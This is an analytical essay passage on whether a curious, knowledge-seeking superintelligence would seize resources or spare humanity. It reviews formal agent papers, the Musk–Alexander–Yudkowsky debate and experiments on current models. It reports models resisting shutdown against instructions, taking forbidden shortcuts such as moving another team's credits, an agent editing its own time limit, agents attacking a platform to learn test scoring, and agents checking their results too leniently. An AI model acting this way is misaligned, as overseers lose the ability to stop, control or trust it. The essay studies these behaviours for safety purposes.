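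*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes an agent called Mentee that explores by handing control to a mentor, and is more likely to do so when it expects to gain more information. This gives a human mentor a part in the agent's learning, but the designers have to build that in because the goal of maximising knowledge does not require it.

None of these papers proves that a knowledge-seeker would accumulate telescopes, power stations or computers. This would be hard to prove for computers, because the papers' ideal agents already have unlimited computing power. Orseau proved in 2011 that, for certain ways of weighting the future, his agent eventually explores as well as one that knew its world from the start. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states that this holds in computable worlds that involve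 no chance.

The case for resource acquisition has to come from the general argument about means and ends. That argument carries over easily to knowledge-seeking agents because they plan in the same way as an ordinary ideal agent. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that the two differ only in their utility functions. If one probe can scan one moon, a thousand probes can scan a thousand moons and yield about 530 bits. As long as there are new, unrelated questions to investigate, the agent's returns are roughly proportional to its resources, which makes it more like a machine that calculates pi than one that looks for a single proof.

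The compression agent would also need storage, because Schmidhuber wants it to keep all its data, and computing power and time to look for shorter descriptions. He notes that its expected utility takes into account how long it will probably last, and therefore the possibility of extending its life.

How soon a knowledge-seeking agent began learning would depend on when its knowledge is measured. Ring and Orseau's agent maximises what it will know a fixed number of steps from now. If those steps spanned a thousand years, it might spend centuries building instruments before using them. The target date also moves forward as time passes, so the agent could keep building more.

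### Musk's argument for a curious AI

Elon Musk hopes that curiosity would lead a superintelligence to protect people. When he presented his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said it should build an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible. Scott Alexander quotes him in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Musk expected such an AI to favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and added that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". He preferred this to programming a morality into the AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

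Human languages, sciences and institutions keep changing, and nothing on Mars is comparable. A knowledge-seeking agent that destroyed humanity would lose the chance to run experiments it hadn't yet thought of. It would therefore have a reason to wait before doing anything irreversible, especially if it didn't know which questions would matter later. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's result about traps supports this only weakly. Their agent avoids situations in which it can't go on learning, but an agent that had destroyed humanity could still study the rest of the universe.

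The blog post *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026) adds that simulated people may not be an adequate substitute for real ones if an agent wants to understand people. Small errors in a simulation could grow until the simulated people behaved quite differently from real ones. If no computer could ever remove such errors, the agent would have a lasting use for real people, although their value could decline as simulations improved, according to the post.

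An agent might also give up little by leaving people alone. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If an agent already controlled the rest and learned in proportion to the energy it used, people would have to supply only about that fraction of its new knowledge to make up for the sunlight it left them. This is probably the best version of Musk's argument, but it requires people to keep teaching the agent at least that much. It also assumes that they don't threaten the agent or occupy anything else it wants, and it doesn't apply to an agent still confined to the Earth.

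### Studying people without keeping them

Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. An AI could likewise be interested in people without caring about their welfare. He suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Researchers have built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

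The formal definitions support this objection. An experiment on people is informative when the agent's theories predict different results. If the agent can already predict how a peaceful and prosperous town will develop, watching it yields no information and no progress in compression. A famine, an untested drug or a strange new form of government might yield a lot. Neither formula includes a penalty for harm to the people involved, so those people could benefit only if the most informative experiments happened to be good for them.

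Alexander also expects the agent to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then continue with simulations. These simulations might not need to be detailed. In the game SimCity, the citizens are little more than a set of preferences about traffic, which is enough for some questions. He predicts that the agent would scan everyone and then get rid of the originals.

The agent could therefore destroy physical objects and still keep much of the information they contained. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, a rate comparable to that of a film of reasonable quality. Over his assumed lifespan of three billion seconds, that is 3 × 10¹⁴ bits. Eight billion people would require 2.4 × 10²⁴ bits, or about 190 million times the peak storage used for the record calculation of pi. This is enormous by present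 standards, but a machine that could dismantle planets could store it easily.

A record of what people experienced wouldn't show how they would respond to something new. To learn that, the agent would need either the people or a good simulation of them, and it is reasonable to worry that a simulation's errors would grow. How much those errors matter depends on what the agent wants to know. It might need a particular person in order to forecast what that person will do in ten years. But if it wanted to learn how societies work in general, it could run thousands of imperfect simulations and look for what they had in common, whereas it could observe only one run of the real world unless it started experimenting on people.

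The agent might also find something more informative to do with the same matter. Alexander mentions sentient lizard-people and a particle accelerator built from the Earth's atoms. *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* is part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue more generally that even if an AI valued interesting things, and people were interesting, other uses of their matter and energy would be far more interesting. If the AI cared about history, it might keep preserved brains or a digital record of where everyone's atoms used to be.

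Yudkowsky and Soares call such alternatives inevitable, which they can't show without knowing how the AI would measure interest. But for Musk's argument to work, living, healthy and free people would have to remain a better source of knowledge than anything else the agent could make from the same resources, not just more interesting than Mars. This is particularly doubtful for the compression agent, which can create its own data and so could keep designing artificial worlds with patterns it had yet to learn.

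A defender might reply that the AI would want human colleagues because a variety of independent minds helps inquiry. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence could design a much wider variety of AI minds that used less energy. Their answer is plausible if the AI wants advice on mathematics or physics. It is less convincing if the AI particularly wants to know what people think, but even then the AI might learn more by asking them than by letting them live as they please.

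### Building the right kind of curiosity

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the curiosity Musk has in mind. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, such as finding lost Mayan cities or sending probes to the moons of Neptune. An AI trained this way might end up wanting to know the position of every atom in the Solar System, which it could achieve, once powerful enough, by emptying the Solar System of atoms. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because they would complicate what it was studying. Or it might value complexity in a way that made random noise more interesting than people.

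Careful definitions can avoid some of these failures. Noise attracts an agent that looks for unpredictable observations, but it gives no reward to an agent that seeks expected information gain or progress in compression. The AI that empties the Solar System resembles the prediction-seeker, because it makes the world easy to know instead of learning about the world as it is. A knowledge-seeker trying to find out which theory is true would not have that reason to remove the evidence.

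These replies help only if training produces an agent with the intended definition of information gain, and practical systems already have to use approximations. They also don't protect the fruit flies, because an agent with a flawless definition would still have no reason to avoid harmful experiments.

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the behaviour of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. After being told not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident shows that an instruction meant to encourage frankness can have very different effects, but it is weak evidence about a superintelligence that really valued truth above all else. For that case, they argue separately that keeping people happy, healthy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths.

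Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be as curious as possible and then tell it to stop if it began to dissect people. An AI with curiosity as its final goal would have a reason to ignore the order to stop. He sympathises with Musk's reluctance to impose one group's morality on everyone, and he thinks understanding the universe is an admirable goal for an AI as long as it isn't the only safeguard. But making curiosity the final goal also imposes somebody's choice on everyone, and that choice may be impossible to reverse.

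### Whether a superintelligence would be curious at all

Bostrom warns against assuming that any superintelligence would become curious without being designed that way. He lists scientific curiosity among the traits that people associate with wisdom but that a superintelligence might lack. A machine that calculates pi, for example, might seek only information that helps it calculate.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine wouldn't have to enjoy discovery for its own sake to make useful discoveries it had no reason to expect. Curious people sometimes make such discoveries, such as treasure under an odd patch of dirt, and a machine that investigated only when it could foresee a benefit might miss them. But it could notice how often such investigations had been useful in the past and set aside some time for them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding the enjoyment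 to taking a pill that makes someone love opening car doors, which wouldn't help them do their shopping.

They think a superintelligence would most likely use this kind of calculation to decide what to investigate, but they don't claim to know. Training could turn useful habits of exploration into final goals, as evolution seems to have done in people. AI systems might therefore develop some form of curiosity, though it would probably differ from ours.

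An agent that is curious only as a means to another goal can also lose interest. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) pursues a reward but sometimes explores, with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, so that probability approaches zero as the expected gain does. Yudkowsky and Soares give the extreme example of a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying different recipes, then make the best one until the end of time. Such an agent would study people only as long as it thought they might improve the cheesecake.

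## What AI systems have done when set mathematical and research tasks

Nobody can test these arguments on a superintelligence, but researchers have observed how existing AI systems attempt assigned mathematics problems and research projects. The most relevant evidence would come from a system that, to help with an intellectual task, obtained computing power or kept itself running in a way its instructions didn't allow.

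The last condition is the hardest to establish. A system might behave this way because training rewarded it for finishing tasks, because it was imitating stories about rebellious machines, or because its instructions were unclear. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing one feature of the situation at a time. If a system takes extra resources only when they would help, for example, their usefulness is probably part of the explanation. Even then, the system may be following a learned habit of getting around obstacles rather than reasoning from its goal each time.

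### Mathematics problems and a shutdown warning

In 2025 Palisade Research, an independent research group, gave AI models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs in the first trials. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

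Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that in a larger version of the experiment, covering thirteen models, the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when Palisade made clear that it should comply even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

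The highest figures are weak evidence of a system going beyond its instructions, because the models were told to solve the problems but not to accept the shutdown. Grok 4's 72 per cent is better evidence, because Grok 4 kept working despite a direct instruction to accept the shutdown. Thorstad still advises caution. This was one study of one harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained after the models were told to comply came from a single model.

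Chin reports that Palisade suggests part of the cause may be reinforcement learning, a type of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If training on mathematics and coding mainly rewards correct final answers, a model may learn to work around obstacles, including some of its instructions. A model trained like this could resist shutdown during a mathematics test without caring about mathematics or its own survival.

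### Whether the instructions were clear

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect all the problems and then submit its answers, so accepting the shutdown meant failing the assignment. The researchers used a stricter measure of compliance than Palisade did. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown, without first trying to save its answers or look around.

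| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| The next request will shut you down | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Shut down now that you have submitted your answers | 100% |

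Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in about 500 runs each.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests why it sometimes failed to comply after the earlier instruction. In those runs, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress, and in 89 per cent of them it also questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that unclear priorities explained the resistance better than a drive to survive.

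The experiment is good evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake, since even the threat of replacement made no difference. It is much weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning. An agent that wanted only to submit its answers would also resist shutdown before submitting them and have no reason to resist afterwards. But such an agent wouldn't accept an early shutdown just because someone said that the shutdown took priority.

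Palisade's researchers agree that the models resisted shutdown largely to complete the task, and say they never claimed otherwise. They add that some of the models they tested still resisted when told to give shutdown priority. They also argue that people can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one shows little about when the behaviour will return. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the test and found them less effective than DeepMind's instructions. Small differences in wording clearly matter, so it is risky to rely on having found the right words.

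A commenter on the post distinguished two forms of instrumental convergence. In the narrow form, a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would stop it from completing its task. In the general form, training makes a model inclined to preserve itself whatever its task. The commenter thought that the narrow form, together with a tendency to follow instructions, explained all the results. Another replied that the narrow reasoning was what had worried people in the first place. The narrow form is enough for the Riemann machine, because the machine has only one task and may work on it for centuries.

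### Whether usefulness makes a difference

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested more directly whether models take forbidden shortcuts because the shortcuts are useful. They gave ten models seven tasks on simulated work computers. In one, a model had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could get a larger allowance by using an account it hadn't been assigned. In another, it had to finish some data analyses before its machine shut down. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, and the researchers varied whether the shortcut was allowed, useful or necessary.

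The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The researchers' comparisons imply these rates for six of the eight conditions:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
| --- | --- |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 (1.9%) |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
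| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

Models used a permitted shortcut far more often when it helped, so they were not using it indiscriminately. They broke the rules most often when they could not complete the task any other way. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that they were acting out a story about a desperate machine.

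The researchers confirmed from the transcripts that 83 of the 86 cases were attempts to complete the task, and in 74 of these the model had tried the official route first. The results don't show whether the models reasoned from a goal to the shortcut or just had a learned habit of trying the next tool when one fails. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the users' interests.

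The cases were also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three tasks accounted for 73. In one of those tasks, models moved credits from another team's budget to keep a cloud service running. In another, they interfered with the closure of a machine they needed for their analyses. The first is a small-scale example of taking resources, and the second of prolonging one's operation. But the task with the larger computing allowance was one of the other four, which together produced only 13 cases in 960 runs.

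When the official way to cover a budget shortfall was blocked, the model GLM-5.1 transferred another team's credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. An agent whose only goal was to finish the task would have no reason to stop there unless it expected the transfer to fail or backfire.

The researchers repeated the blocked condition with the Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most cases. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the rules reduced this to 4, as did an official way to report being stuck. The samples are small, but they suggest that giving a system an acceptable way to fail can prevent many violations.

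### What training on mathematics does

If rewarding models for correct answers teaches them to seek power, the effect should grow during training. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues examined whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They used InstrumentalEval, a test of 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share people's values, and deception. Another AI model judges whether each answer contains reasoning towards instrumental goals. The test measures only what models write, which they can't act on.

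In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same tasks to successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a fairly small model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training.

| Stage of training | Tasks with instrumental reasoning, out of 76 |
| --- | --- |
| After learning from example answers | 19 (25.0%) |
| After learning which of two answers is preferable | 29 (38.2%) |
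| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 (46.1%) |
| Step 800 | 17 (22.4%) |
| Final version | 9 (11.8%) |

The reinforcement learning used problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The rate rose at first but ended at less than half its starting value. For a larger version of the model, the rate also fell overall, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

This counts against the prediction that more training of this type always produces more instrumental reasoning. It is weaker evidence about training in which gaining power would improve a model's score. A model that answers a textbook problem in a few pages of text usually can't improve its score by acquiring computers or preventing a shutdown, so the training does little to encourage either. The peak is also uncertain, because two judging models gave the same verdict on only 55 per cent of the answers at step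 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final version.

Scores on this test depend heavily on the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) compares two short additions to the prompt, one telling the model to put uninterrupted completion of its objective first and the other telling it to be transparent and accept being overruled. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model gave instrumental answers 81.7 per cent of the time with the first addition and 2.8 per cent with the second. The model could evidently produce either type of answer on request, perhaps by following the instruction or by imitating texts about machines that behave in these ways. Hoscilowicz points out that several incompatible explanations of what happens inside a model can fit the same outputs, so a high score on this test can't show that a model has a goal of its own.

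### Research agents and their budgets

The AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, ran experiments and wrote papers about them. In 2024 the company reported that when an experiment took too long, the system had sometimes tried to extend its time limit by editing the code that set it, instead of making the experiment faster. This is a very modest form of seeking resources for research. Many programmers would do the same, and the system had learned from programmers' work, so imitation explains the behavior about as well as reasoning from a goal does.

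Later research agents have often used fewer resources than they were given. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra computing power for experiments, and full internet access. The researchers encouraged the agents to spend their remaining budgets, but both finished with more than half of the $3,000 left.

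One of the agents had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents had their drafts reviewed by another AI system, which never recommended acceptance. At the original deadline, the agents described what they would do with more time, and the researchers then gave them an unplanned extra 24 hours. The people who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues looked for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results to make them look better, and found none.

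An agent that maximised its chance of success would not have left so many free resources unused, since using them couldn't hurt and its drafts still weren't good enough. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the waste partly to the agents' poor grasp of time and money. The waste is decent evidence that these agents weren't maximisers, but weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably know when more experiments were worthwhile.

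Other agents have also stopped early. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a materials research agent that had 24 hours for each investigation and never used all of them. A separate program kept prompting it to continue, and a run ended only when the agent had used none of its tools for three rounds in a row. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports on agents that had to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers from American national laboratories. They reduced the scope of their own tasks and checked their results too leniently, unlike Bostrom's paperclip agent, which would never stop checking its work. Longer runs didn't necessarily produce better papers.

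A more alarming case came from tests of hacking skills, during which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the evaluation group METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. They sought this knowledge in order to pass, so curiosity was not their final goal. The attack fits reasoning from goal to means better than most of the other cases, but training to pass tests may have produced both the goal and the agents' persistence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

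### Why a task isn't a final goal

There is no good evidence that any of these systems has a purely intellectual final goal. People gave each system its task, and it may have worked hard because it had learned, for example, to follow instructions, to produce work that people approve of, or to get high marks from an automatic checker.

Withdrawing a request is one way to test whether a system is doing a task or pursuing a final goal, since only a system with a final goal would have a reason to continue. In Google DeepMind's experiment, all three models stopped once they had clear permission to abandon the problems. This behavior fits doing a requested task much better than pursuing a final goal. It isn't conclusive, because a system with a final goal might also stop if it expected resistance to fail, or if it suspected a test and wanted people to trust it later.

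The experiments give some support to one part of the argument about the Riemann machine. They show that a conflict between a shutdown and an ordinary assignment can be enough to make a system interfere with the shutdown, even without a fear of death. They also show that current models can find ways to get resources or keep working that nobody pointed out to them.

These experiments can't show how often a machine with a purely intellectual final goal would behave this way. When GPT-5.5 left its task unfinished, it may have been giving weight to the rules for their own sake, which the Riemann machine by definition would not do. The low rates in *Instrumental Choices* are therefore reassuring about the models in the study but provide little evidence about the Riemann machine. The high rates in Palisade's experiment don't apply to it either, because they depended heavily on how the models interpreted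 their instructions.

None of the experiments gave a system a choice close to the one in the thought experiment. The shortcuts were small, the tasks were short, and most of the tasks were possible with the resources provided. In a closer test, researchers would train a system only to settle difficult questions, not to follow instructions or avoid harm. They would give it some problems on which more computing power helped and others on which it didn't, in an environment where it could do no damage. If the system tried to get extra computers only for the first type of problem, that would be much better evidence for the argument than anything a general-purpose assistant has done.
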